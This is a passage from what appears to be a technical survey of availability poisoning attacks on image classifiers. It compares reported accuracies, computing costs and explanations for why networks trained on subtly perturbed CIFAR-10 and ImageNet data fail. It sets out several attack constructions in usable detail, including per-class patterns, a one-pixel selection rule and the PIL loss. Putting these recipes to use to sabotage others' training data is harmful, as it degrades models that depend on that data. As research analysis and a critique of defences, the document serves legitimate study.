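Most of the accuracies above date from 2021. Two teams repeated the attacks in 2026 and usually measured higher accuracies. Error-maximising perturbations left a ResNet-18 with 6.25% accuracy in the original paper, 11.21% when Zhu and colleagues tested them and 19.11% when Liu and colleagues did. For error-minimising perturbations, the corresponding figures were 19.93%, 24.17% and 24.82%. All three figures for each attack are for the same architecture, so the differences do not mean that networks have become more resistant.

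One cause is that the papers trained the learner for different lengths of time and at different learning rates. Huang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues for 100, Liu and colleagues also for 100, Tao and colleagues for 150, and Zhu and colleagues for 200. Even when trained on clean data, the ResNet-18 in Liu and colleagues' comparison of attacks reached 91.45% test accuracy, about three points lower than in the other papers.

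Data augmentation has a larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained on the same perturbed photographs with different kinds of augmentation:

| Perturbations | None | Flips and crops | CutMix | MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 83.93% | 91.45% | 93.49% | 93.87% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 35.90% | 19.11% | 11.64% | 20.30% |
| Error-minimising | 21.43% | 24.82% | 29.39% | 48.26% |
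| Yuan and Wu | 27.60% | 30.22% | 15.80% | 17.34% |

CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another, and MixUp blends two photographs and their labels. Without augmentation, the error-minimising attack was the strongest of the three and the error-maximising attack was the weakest, but the error-maximising attack was the strongest when training used flips and crops.

Results for the same augmentation also vary between papers. Huang and colleagues measured 58.51% accuracy when training with MixUp on data with error-minimising perturbations, while Liu and colleagues measured 48.26% and Zhu and colleagues 27.22%.

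The attacks also differ because each team recomputes the perturbations with its own surrogate and settings. This probably explains part of the disagreement over Feng and colleagues' autoencoder. Tao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 15.76% and Fowl and colleagues measured 31.10%, both with a ResNet-18 and almost the same budget. A team also has more reason to tune its own attack than a rival's, though nobody has measured how much this matters here.

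A ten-point difference between two papers' results is therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger, but comparisons within a paper are more reliable. Fowl and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all found error-maximising perturbations more harmful than error-minimising ones with their usual training settings.

Computing times are no easier to compare. Liu and colleagues needed 28 minutes to compute error-minimising perturbations for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues report 3.6 hours for their mutual-information attack. They describe this as about one and a half times as long as the error-minimising attack takes, which implies about 2.4 hours for the latter. Fowl and colleagues needed six hours on four graphics processors, but estimate that using a ready-made surrogate and a single starting point would cut this by a factor of eight.

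The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test photographs after standard training. All the attacks have a budget of about 8/255.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Surrogate | Reported cost | Accuracy in 2021 | Accuracy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Feng and colleagues) | Raises the clean loss after one simulated training step | Classifier trained alongside the autoencoder | 7,412 min | 15.76%, 31.10% | – |
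| Neural tangent attack (Yuan and Wu) | Raises the clean loss predicted by a kernel formula | Infinitely wide network | – | – | 23.11%, 30.22% |
| Game-theoretic generator (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) | Seeks the equilibrium of the two-level game | Classifier trained alongside the generator | – | – | 12.04% |
| Error-maximising (Fowl and colleagues) | Raises the loss on the correct label, or lowers it on a wrong one | Fixed ResNet-18 | 6 h on four processors | 6.25% untargeted, 7.25% targeted | 11.21%, 19.11% |
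| P1 (Tao and colleagues) | Lowers the loss on a wrong label | Fixed VGG-16 | 38.5 min | 15.70% | – |
| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | Lowers the loss on the correct label | ResNet-18 that trains in alternation | 60% of a training run | 19.93% | 24.17%, 24.82% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise (Huang and colleagues) | The same, with one perturbation per class | ResNet-18 that trains in alternation | 10% of a training run | 16.42% | – |
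| P2 (Tao and colleagues) | Lowers the loss on the correct label | Fixed VGG-16 | 38.5 min | 61.35% | – |
| P3 (Tao and colleagues) | As P1, with one perturbation per class | Fixed VGG-16 | 30.5 min | 9.40% | – |
| P4 (Tao and colleagues) | As P2, with one perturbation per class | Fixed VGG-16 | 30.5 min | 13.58% | – |

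## Attacks that need only a linear model or no model at all

Some of the attacks on deep networks that need the least computation use no gradients and no information about the photographs except their labels. Tao and colleagues made a random pattern for each class, drawing each value uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. The patterns for CIFAR-10 contain 30,720 numbers in total and took six seconds to make. They reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.12%.

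Random patterns are unreliable, though. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, tested random class patterns with an ℓ2 length of 1, the typical length of Tao and colleagues' patterns. Accuracy was 18.45% for a ResNet-18 and 9.96% for a DenseNet, but 81.98% for a VGG-19. At half that length, the patterns had no effect on the ResNet-18, which reached 93.76%. The results at length 1 are almost the reverse of Tao and colleagues', whose patterns worked on a ResNet-18 but failed on DenseNet-121.

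So a network's vulnerability to random patterns is probably not fixed by its architecture. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on data with random patterns added, using nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, its accuracy averaged 33%, with a spread of 31 points. More structured patterns lower accuracy more consistently.

### Uniform patches

The synthetic patterns in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* are designed so that a linear classifier could read the class from the perturbation alone. Leaving colour aside, the construction for a 32 × 32 photograph is:

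1. Assign each class a different corner of a 25-dimensional hypercube.
2. For each photograph, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Turn each of the point's 25 coordinates into an 8 × 8 patch of a single value, arrange the patches in a 5 × 5 grid, and crop the grid to 32 × 32.
4. Scale the result to the ℓ2 budget of 1.30 and add it to the photograph.

Each photograph gets its own perturbation. If all the photographs in a class shared one, a learner who obtained the original version of a single photograph could work out the perturbation and subtract it from the rest.

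The patterns take less than three seconds to make on one processor core, even for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where error-minimising perturbations took more than 28,000 seconds. They reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on the ImageNet subset. VGG-11 kept the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 28.3%.

The attack fails without the patches if the learner randomly crops and flips the training photographs. The paper suggests that patches help because neighbouring pixels are also similar in natural images. This can't be the whole explanation, since Tao and colleagues' random patterns have no patches and still worked despite the same crops and flips.

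### A fixed rule for neighbouring pixels

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give each class a rule instead of a pattern. The attacker fills the first two rows and columns of the perturbation with random numbers, then slides a 3 × 3 window across it. Eight of the nine values in the window are already known, and the rule determines the ninth:

$$\delta_t = \beta_1\delta_{t-1} + \beta_2\delta_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8\delta_{t-8}$$

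The weights β are fixed for each class and colour channel. The process is autoregressive, meaning that each value depends on earlier ones. Finally, the attacker cuts off the random edge and scales the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 1.

Each photograph's perturbation has a different random start, so perturbations within a class look different, but they are easy to classify for anyone who knows the rules. If the rule is correct, the weighted sum of the eight values minus the ninth is zero at every position. This calculation is a convolution, the basic operation of most image networks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this principle to set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, and it classified 50,000 bare perturbations without errors or any training.

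The attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.75% and a vision transformer's to 19.66%. The transformer result surprised Sandoval-Segura and colleagues because they had aimed the attack at convolutions. The same ten rules reduced accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10, which also have ten classes. With half the ℓ2 budget, the attack still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.28%, while error-minimising perturbations with that budget left it at 48.07%.

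Adding images with these perturbations to a small clean training set can also lower test accuracy. A network trained on a clean 5% of CIFAR-10 reached 74.97%. Adding the other 95% in perturbed form lowered this to 62.69%, still far above guessing. The lower figure is an average over four runs that varied widely.

Attacks that need no model are not always faster. Searching for ten stable and sufficiently different sets of rules took about 11 hours on one processor, although attackers can reuse the rules. Liu and colleagues found that the attack took 4.2 hours on CIFAR-10, about nine times as long as error-minimising perturbations, which need a deep surrogate.

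### A single pixel

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, change one pixel per photograph. All photographs of a class get the same new colour at the same position. To choose it, the attacker tries all 1,024 positions with eight extreme colours (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan), which makes 8,192 candidates per class. Let $d$ be the difference between a photograph's original pixel and the new colour, summed over the three colour channels. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest

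$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\operatorname{Var}[d]}$$

where the mean and variance are over all photographs of the class. A high score means that the new colour differs from the old one by a large and steady amount, so the pixel stands out in nearly every photograph.

The search takes about 30 seconds for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered photographs reached 15.56% test accuracy, or 9.74% when three pixels were changed in each. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, changing one of the 50,176 pixels in each photograph lowered accuracy from 76.18% to 9.68%. Wu and colleagues also report that a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 still learned the shortcut when they fine-tuned it on the altered photographs.

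### A different blur for each class

In *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), the attacker draws one random filter per class and applies it to every photograph of that class, instead of adding a pattern. The filter blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with a weighted combination of the pixels in a square around it. The square is 3 × 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 9 × 9 for the larger ImageNet photographs.

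Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, reproduced the attack with a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell from 94.34% to 23.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.76% to 2.68% on an ImageNet subset. Most of the drop occurs because the network learns to recognise the filters. It classified 93.17% of test photographs correctly when Kim and Sandoval-Segura blurred them with their own class's filter, and 6.38% when they used another class's filter. Sadasivan and colleagues found that blurring lowers accuracy by only about four points when it does not depend on the class.

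### Perturbation-Induced Linearization

Liu and colleagues do use a surrogate, but the simplest one possible. Their linear classifier multiplies the 3,072 colour values by a table of weights to get a score for each class, with no hidden layers and no constant term. In Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), the attacker trains this classifier on the clean photographs, fixes its weights, and takes 30 PGD-style steps to find a perturbation for each photograph. The steps minimise

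$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta), y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta), \text{uniform}\big)$$

with λ = 0.9 and no colour value changing by more than 8/255.

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the perturbation alone. It is low when the classifier can predict the label "cat" from δ without the photograph. Liu and colleagues call this part shortcut learning.

The second term, called semantic obfuscation, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $L_{\text{KL}}$ to measure how far the classifier's probabilities are from 10% for each class after the attacker has subtracted δ from the photograph. The term is zero when the classifier detects no evidence for any class in the altered photograph.

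The attacker publishes $x - \delta$ rather than $x + \delta$ because subtraction lets one perturbation be good for both terms. A linear classifier's scores for $x - \delta$ are its scores for $x$ minus its scores for $\delta$. Suppose a cat photograph scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. If $\delta$ has the same scores, the classifier labels $\delta$ a cat, and the published photograph scores 0 for every class. Adding $\delta$ would raise the cat score to 4, so a perturbation that was good for the first term would be bad for the second.

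The formula also allows δ to overshoot. If δ's cat score rises from 2 to 6, the published photograph scores −4 for "cat", evidence against the correct class. The second term hardly penalises this, because it is at most $\ln(10/9) \approx 0.105$ when one class is ruled out and the other nine remain equally likely, and its weight of 0.1 reduces that to about 0.01. The total loss falls from 0.72 to 0.03. δ is therefore likely to overshoot wherever the budget permits, and PIL then resembles the reversal attack in the two-Gaussian model. This fits Liu and colleagues' description, in which the network learns a negative correlation between δ and the label.

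PIL took 40.5 seconds to perturb CIFAR-10, about a fortieth of the time that error-minimising perturbations took. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 12.77% on CIFAR-10, from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class ImageNet subset, where guessing would give 1%. The attack did the least damage on SVHN with MobileNet-V2, which still reached 28.48% accuracy.

Nearly all of the damage comes from the first term. A ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.12% with that term alone. The second term alone left it at 90.71%, almost the same as with clean data. A linear classifier gets only about 40% of CIFAR-10 right, so removing the evidence it uses still leaves a deep network much to learn from. The second term mainly makes the attack more reliable. When the learner blanked out a random square in each training photograph, accuracy was 21.58% with the first term alone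 and 12.34% with both.

Training the linear classifier beforehand strengthens the attack but is not essential. When the learner rotated the training photographs, test accuracy was 18.15% if the attacker had trained the linear classifier and 27.99% if not.

### Which of these changes are slight?

All these attacks keep the labels, but not all of them make small changes. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured the average size of several kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10, and the table combines their figures with the stated budgets of the other attacks. An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 can fairly be compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget, because it is the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that moves every colour value by the full 8 steps.

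| Attack | Time | ResNet-18 accuracy | ℓ2 length | Largest change to one value, in steps of 1/255 | Within ℓ∞ 8/255 | Within ℓ2 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class patterns | 6 s | 10.12% | about 1.00 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic patches | under 3 s | 13.54% | up to 1.30 | – | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Autoregressive | 4.2 h | 11.75% | 0.99 | 23 | No | Yes |
| One pixel | 30 s | 15.56% | 1.07 | 173 | No | Yes |
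| Class-wise blur | – | 23.25% | 6.63 | 138 | No | No |
| Class-wise blur, clipped to 8/255 | 9 s | 87.45% | at most 1.74 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| PIL | 41 s | 12.77% | at most 1.74 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The formal definition allows any distance and any budget, so whether an attack meets it depends on which ones are chosen. Random class patterns and PIL are delusive attacks by the usual ℓ∞ standard. Autoregressive perturbations exceed that limit as published, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested a version scaled down to 8/255, which is within the limit and still reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 20.49%.

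Whether the one-pixel attack makes a small change depends on the norm. The ℓ2 length of the change cannot exceed $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, because a pixel has only three values, each between 0 and 1. But the attack changes a colour value by 173 steps on average, more than twenty times the ℓ∞ budget, so a learner who prepares only for small ℓ∞ changes is not prepared for it.

Researchers also disagree about whether people would notice the pixel. Wu and colleagues consider their altered photographs indistinguishable from the originals, while Kim and Sandoval-Segura call the change noticeable. The size of the picture probably matters, since a bright dot is easier to spot among 1,024 pixels than among 50,176.

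The class-wise blur is not slight by either norm. Liu and colleagues measured an average change of 21.87 steps per colour value, while the other attacks usually allow at most 8. They also measured image quality using the peak signal-to-noise ratio and the structural similarity index, for which values above 30 decibels and 0.95 usually indicate a high-quality copy. The blurred photographs scored 18.8 decibels and 0.80, compared with 30.2 and 0.95 for PIL. A person can still recognise the cat in a blurred photograph, so the attack meets the definition's requirement that labels remain correct, but not its requirement that changes be slight.

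When Liu and colleagues clipped the blur so that no value changed by more than 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 87.45% accuracy, four points less than after training on clean data. With the unclipped blur, it reached only 24.74%. Clipping treats each colour value separately, so the result is no longer a filtered copy of the photograph, and the link between filter and label becomes harder to detect. Blurring might still work within the limit if an attacker chose filters gentle enough to need no clipping. In training without data augmentation, even the clipped blur lowered accuracy from 83.93% to 65.47%.

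## Why deep networks fail: the competing explanations

An attacker can reduce a deep network's test accuracy to near chance with perturbations that raise a surrogate model's loss, perturbations that lower it, or patterns unrelated to the photographs. Most explanations of the damage were first developed for one of these attacks, so a harder test is whether they also explain the others.

### Features of the wrong class

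Fowl and colleagues argue that error-maximising perturbations add useful features of another class to correctly labelled photographs, so the network learns real features but attaches the wrong labels to them. Their relabelling experiment supports this, as do test accuracies below chance.

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) retrained only the last layer of damaged networks. The earlier layers of a ResNet-18 turn a photograph into 512 features, and the last layer combines these linearly into a score for each class. If the features are sound and the last layer only links them to the wrong classes, retraining that layer should repair the network.

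They trained networks on perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs and saved a copy after every pass through the data. For each copy, they froze the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer to 5,000 clean photographs. The table gives the result for the best copy.

| Perturbation | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, for comparison | – | 35.97% |
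| Error-maximising | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random class patterns | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| One pixel | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Synthetic patches | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% |

As the explanation predicts, the features kept improving throughout training with error-maximising perturbations, even as ordinary test accuracy fell below 10%. On SVHN, a new last layer brought accuracy to 87.06%, compared with 32.05% for an untrained network. None of the three other perturbations tested on SVHN beat the untrained network.

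A high score in the last column is not enough to establish the explanation, because random class patterns also score well and contain no features of any class. With those patterns, the network's best features appeared early in training, when it was still learning from the photographs themselves, and later training ruined them. The same happened with autoregressive perturbations. Neural tangent perturbations behaved more like error-maximising ones, with features that improved until the end of training, so these perturbations may also contain some features of other classes.

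Choosing the best copy by its test accuracy slightly inflates all these results. They also depend on the architecture. With GoogLeNet, autoregressive perturbations left features about eight points worse than those of an untrained network. Someone with 5,000 clean photographs also hardly needs the repaired network, since training a new ResNet-18 on that many gave 69% to 83% accuracy in the comparisons described earlier. The experiment is good evidence about what the network has learned, but weaker evidence that the perturbed data are worth collecting.

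In any case, the explanation does not extend to error-minimising perturbations or to patterns that come from no class at all.

### Nothing left to learn

Huang and colleagues explain their own attack differently. They say an error-minimising perturbation brings the loss on a photograph close to zero, so training on that photograph barely changes the network.

The last-layer experiment supports a weak version of this claim. A ResNet-18 trained on error-minimising perturbations had features hardly better than those of an untrained network, and slightly worse when the perturbations were class-wise. A vision transformer did learn some useful features, reaching 49.57% accuracy with a new last layer, compared with 37.40% for an untrained transformer.

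The stronger claim, that there is nothing to learn, is hard to defend. The attacker's surrogate reaches near-zero loss by the end of its training, but the learner starts with a new network, which gives each class a probability of roughly 10% and so has a loss of about 2.3 on both perturbed and clean photographs. That network has to learn something to reduce its loss.

Huang and colleagues argue that sample-wise perturbations have no explicit correlation with the labels, and that the network ignores examples with a low loss. But *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* reports that a linear classifier given the error-minimising perturbations without the photographs predicted every label correctly, so these perturbations do correlate with the labels, and in a very simple way.

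A low loss is also neither sufficient for the damage, as the weak P2 attack shows, nor necessary, since error-maximising perturbations raise the loss.

### An easy shortcut

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* argues that the perturbations are so easy to learn that the network relies on them and neglects the rest of the picture. The paper compares this to a model that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Simplicity bias is the tendency to settle on a simple rule when several rules fit the data. The MNIST-CIFAR experiment described earlier is an extreme case, in which the network relied on the attached digit and ignored the vehicle.

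In the paper, "easy" means linearly separable, so a linear classifier can assign each perturbation to its class. In its experiments, linear classifiers fitted to perturbations from five attacks on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy on four and 91.5% on the fifth, untargeted error-maximising perturbations. The same kind of classifier reached 49.9% on clean photographs. High dimensionality does not explain the separability, because a linear classifier cannot perfectly fit arbitrary data with 50,000 examples and only 3,072 numbers in each. The surrogate's activation function does not explain it either, since replacing the usual piecewise linear function with a smooth one changed little.

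The paper then worked in the other direction and built separable perturbations from scratch, the synthetic patches, which did similar damage.

#### Moving perturbations to other photographs

Networks trained on images with error-minimising perturbations often classify an unrelated test photograph by the perturbation added to it. Liu and colleagues used the same test and found this behaviour in networks trained on data altered by several other attacks.

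Networks predicted the perturbation's class 96.36% of the time when trained on PIL perturbations, 99.52% when trained on autoregressive ones and 88.49% when trained on neural tangent ones. For these attacks, the network has almost certainly learned the perturbation and makes little use of the photograph. When the perturbation is missing, the predictions of a network trained on PIL data become uncertain, and it assigns most clean photographs to a few classes such as car, bird and truck.

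Error-minimising perturbations built to withstand adversarial training are an exception. They are almost as separable as the others, and they lowered ordinary accuracy to 23.24%, yet the network followed them only 17.97% of the time when they were added to a different photograph. What it learned from them seems to depend on the photograph they were made for, which should not happen with a linear cue.

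#### Is the shortcut linear?

Autoregressive perturbations are the clearest counterexample to the idea that these attacks work because their perturbations are linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to them and reached only 39.58% training accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean photographs, yet the attack still works very well. The perturbations are simple in another sense, because a small convolutional network can separate them easily.

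The learner also trains on perturbed photographs, never on the perturbations alone. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to perturbed photographs, the classifiers still fitted 100% of those with error-minimising perturbations but only 62.40% of those with error-maximising ones, not far above the 53.94% for clean photographs. Error-maximising perturbations are among the most damaging attacks, and a cue that a linear classifier can barely find is unlikely to explain their effect.

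They also tested whether removing the cue would restore accuracy. They fitted a linear classifier to the perturbed photographs, then removed the ten directions it used from every photograph. Networks trained on the resulting photographs reached 90.37% accuracy under random class patterns and 87.99% under synthetic patches, so a linear cue causes nearly all the damage in those two cases. But accuracy stayed below 15% under error-maximising and autoregressive perturbations.

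Separability is not always sufficient either. Without their patches, the synthetic perturbations fail once the learner crops and flips the photographs, although they are just as separable before cropping. Random class patterns are also separable, but networks learn much about the photographs before they come to rely on the patterns. If a linear cue were always the easiest thing to learn, networks should learn the patterns first.

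Zhu and colleagues also object that a linear shortcut should hurt a linear classifier most, yet a linear classifier loses far less accuracy than a ResNet-18. Its accuracy was still above 30% on all four kinds of perturbed CIFAR-10 data that they tested.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues measured separability without data augmentation, but their settings for training the learner include random flips and shifts of up to four pixels. A linear classifier has a separate weight for every pixel, so it finds a cue much harder to use when the cue's position varies. A convolutional network can still detect the cue because it applies the same filters across the whole image. The result may therefore be better evidence about the effect of these shifts than about shortcuts.

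A looser claim fits more of the evidence, namely that most attacks supply a cue that the learner's particular network can pick up easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues similarly suggest that "simple" is a better description than "linearly separable". But the looser claim risks becoming circular, because any successful perturbation can count as easy to learn unless someone measures that ease separately from how much the perturbation lowers test accuracy.

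### A more linear network

Liu and colleagues claim that the perturbations change the kind of function the network computes. They think a deep network trained on perturbed data behaves more like a linear model and loses its ability to represent complicated things such as animals.

Liu and colleagues measure the network's linearity indirectly, by attacking clean test photographs with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step version of PGD. The attack calculates the gradient once, at the starting point, and follows it. This works well if the network is nearly linear, because the gradient then hardly changes along the way. They therefore treat a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of greater linearity.

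The accuracy of a network already at chance can't fall further, so the experiments mostly used mixtures of clean and perturbed data. One ResNet-18 trained on a half-perturbed dataset, and another trained on the clean half alone. With PIL perturbations, a step of 1/255 lowered the first network's accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33% and the second's from 87.69% to 59.69%, so the first lost 16.40 points more. All eight attacks tested produced an extra drop, ranging from 9.60 to 25.44 points at this step size.

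The effect is less regular when a smaller share of the photographs is perturbed. When 30% had error-maximising perturbations, the network trained on the mixture lost slightly less accuracy than the one trained on clean photographs alone, at all four step sizes.

The larger problem is what the one-step attack measures. Let $m(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival, so that the prediction is right when $m$ is positive. For an exactly linear network, the most damaging step of size ε changes this margin to

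$$m(x') = m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla m\|_1$$

where the last factor adds up the sizes of all the gradient's entries. The step succeeds if the margin is small compared with the gradient. A perfectly linear classifier whose boundary lies far from the data would lose nothing, and a strongly curved network with large gradients could lose everything. The proxy therefore mixes linearity with plain fragility.

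Other measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that the network is fragile. They calculated how strongly its outputs respond to small input changes in different directions. After training on PIL data, the response was greater in almost every direction. The largest value rose from 69.03 to 72.76, and the smallest more than doubled, from 0.334 to 0.799. Because these figures are averages, they can't show whether the network responds in the same way at every photograph, as a linear network would. A better test would compare an attack that takes one large step with one that takes many small steps of the same total size, because the extra steps gain nothing against a linear network.

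The same explanation accounts for the network's fragility. A network that has learned to rely on patterns of at most 8/255 will also respond to them at test time, and the one-step attack adds such patterns to the test inputs.

Linearity would not explain all of the lost accuracy. The linear classifiers of Zhu and colleagues kept more than 30% accuracy on perturbed data. A deep network that had merely become linear should do about as well, but most do considerably worse.

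### Less shared information

Zhu and colleagues look for a quantity that falls under every successful attack. They compare the features $Z$ that the network computes for a clean photograph with the features $Z'$ it computes for the perturbed copy, and ask how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information measures this:

$$I(Z, Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z, z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

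The mutual information between $Z$ and $Z'$ is zero if they are independent. If $Z$ is a fair coin toss and $Z'$ always matches it, the mutual information is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If $Z'$ differs from $Z$ one time in ten, it drops to about 0.37.

Estimating mutual information for hundreds of features at once is very difficult, so Zhu and colleagues use a substitute that projects the features onto random directions and averages the mutual information of the resulting single numbers. For a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712. Random noise, which does almost no harm, lowered it by 0.038. The eight established attacks they tested lowered it by 0.072 to 0.150. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar pattern.

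The reported rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the loss of accuracy is 0.78, where 1 means the attacks fall in the same order on both quantities and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Linear separability correlates much more weakly with the loss of accuracy, at 0.03 for the bare perturbations and 0.28 for the perturbed photographs.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the 0.78 correlation for mutual information includes harmless random noise as one of ten cases, while the figures for separability leave it out. Without the noise, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70. It drops to 0.57 without the attack that Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. With only eight attacks left, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. Mutual information still predicts the damage better than separability does, but the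 evidence is weaker than it looks from the 0.78 alone.

#### Deeper networks

Mutual information also falls more in deeper networks, which lose more accuracy. Zhu and colleagues reason that a linear classifier's features are the pixels themselves, so a small perturbation budget cannot change them much, whereas successive layers can amplify a small change. Error-minimising perturbations lowered mutual information by 0.037 and accuracy by 7 points for a linear classifier, compared with 0.072 and 70 points for a ResNet-18.

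These two models differ in much more than depth. Comparing networks within one family is cleaner but less informative, because even the shallower network suffers nearly all the damage. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the fall in mutual information grew from 0.072 to 0.089, and the loss of accuracy grew from 70.28 to 72.23 points. More than half of the extra accuracy loss came from the deeper network's higher accuracy on clean data.

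#### From the bound to an attack

To turn the idea into an attack, Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on mutual information. If the perturbed features of each class $Y$ roughly follow a bell curve in $d$ dimensions with covariance $\Sigma_Y$, then

$$I(Z, Z') \le \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y[\log\det\Sigma_Y] - H(Z' \mid Z) + \text{a small error}$$

The determinant measures how widely the features of a class spread, and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the perturbed features that remains once the clean ones are known. (The printed theorem has a plus sign before this term, but the derivation gives a minus.) Squeezing the features of each class together lowers the second term. Zhu and colleagues treat the third as constant for a given attack and training method. But adjusting the perturbations changes the attack, so the third term may also fall and cancel some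 of the gain. The bound is a reasonable motivation for the attack but does not guarantee that it works.

The attack, called MI-UE, alternates between training a surrogate and updating the perturbations, as Huang and colleagues do. Its perturbations make the surrogate's features more alike within a class and less alike between classes. It reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a 100-class ImageNet subset, all about chance level. Even with half the usual budget, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.49%.

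#### Cause or restatement?

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing for a cause when they modified existing attacks by adding a term that penalises mutual information. The term lowered the learner's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62% under the error-minimising attack, and from 11.21% to 10.01% under the error-maximising attack, where accuracy had little room to fall further.

But an attacker cannot lower mutual information without changing the perturbations in other ways. A good shortcut also produces features that are alike within a class and different between classes. MI-UE's perturbations are 99.89% linearly separable, so the shortcut explanation predicts the attack's success equally well.

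There is also a more general reason that the fall in mutual information may restate the failure rather than explain it. If a network classifies by the perturbation rather than the animal, its features for the clean photograph, which has no perturbation, will have little to do with its features for the perturbed copy, so mutual information falls. The fall would then result from whatever made the network rely on the perturbation.

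The evidence hardest to reconcile with the mutual-information explanation comes from Zhu and colleagues' own measurements. Error-minimising perturbations lowered mutual information by 0.072 with standard training and by 0.073 with adversarial training, but accuracy fell by 70.28 percentage points with standard training and by only 0.53 with adversarial training. A fall in mutual information of this size therefore does not have to reduce accuracy much. This is consistent with their theory, which proves only that the upper limit on clean error rises as mutual information falls, not that the error itself rises.

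### The loss landscape

In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) study the problem through the loss landscape, the surface given by the training loss at every setting of the network's parameters. Training moves downhill on this surface, and researchers often call the point where it ends sharp or flat, depending on how quickly the loss rises nearby.

The loss landscape could help explain the failure because it has at least two kinds of low point, networks that recognise animals and networks that rely on the perturbations. Any explanation has to show why training reaches one kind and not the other. The last-layer experiment suggests that the path training takes matters. Under random class patterns, training first moves towards useful features and then away from them, so the sharpness of the final point may explain only part of the failure.

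### Which explanation fits which attack

Wrong-class features and shortcuts together explain most of the attacks, though neither explains all of them. Greater linearity and lower mutual information occur under every attack for which the papers report them, but they look more like symptoms than causes. The last two columns of the table therefore give measurements rather than judgements about whether the explanation fits. The first is the extra accuracy lost to a one-step attack of 1/255 when half the data are perturbed, and the second is the fall in estimated mutual information when all the data are perturbed.

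| Attack | Features of the wrong class | Nothing left to learn | Linear shortcut | Extra one-step loss | Fall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising | Yes | No, the loss rises | Doubtful, since the cue is hard to find in the photographs | 25.4 points | 0.125 |
| Error-minimising | No | Only in that the network learns little about the photographs | Yes | 13.4 points | 0.072 |
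| Error-minimising, built to withstand adversarial training | No | As above | Doubtful, since the cue rarely works on other photographs | 17.5 points | 0.083 |
| Neural tangent | Possibly in part | No | Yes | 17.5 points | 0.100 |
| Random class patterns | No | No | Yes, but the network learns it late | – | – |
| Synthetic patches | No | No | Yes | 14.3 points | – |
| One pixel | No | No | Yes | – | – |
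| Autoregressive | No | No | No, but a convolutional network finds the cue easily | 25.2 points | 0.150 |
| PIL | Possibly in part | No | Yes, by design | 16.4 points | – |
| MI-UE | No evidence | No | Yes | – | 0.215 |

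## Defences and the attacks built to withstand them

The attacker's limit of ε also helps the learner, because every original training photograph must lie within ε of its perturbed copy. A network that classifies correctly everywhere within ε of the perturbed photographs must therefore classify the originals correctly too, although the learner never sees them. Adversarial training aims to produce such a network, and Tao and colleagues proved a theorem that formalises this argument.

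### A bound on the natural risk

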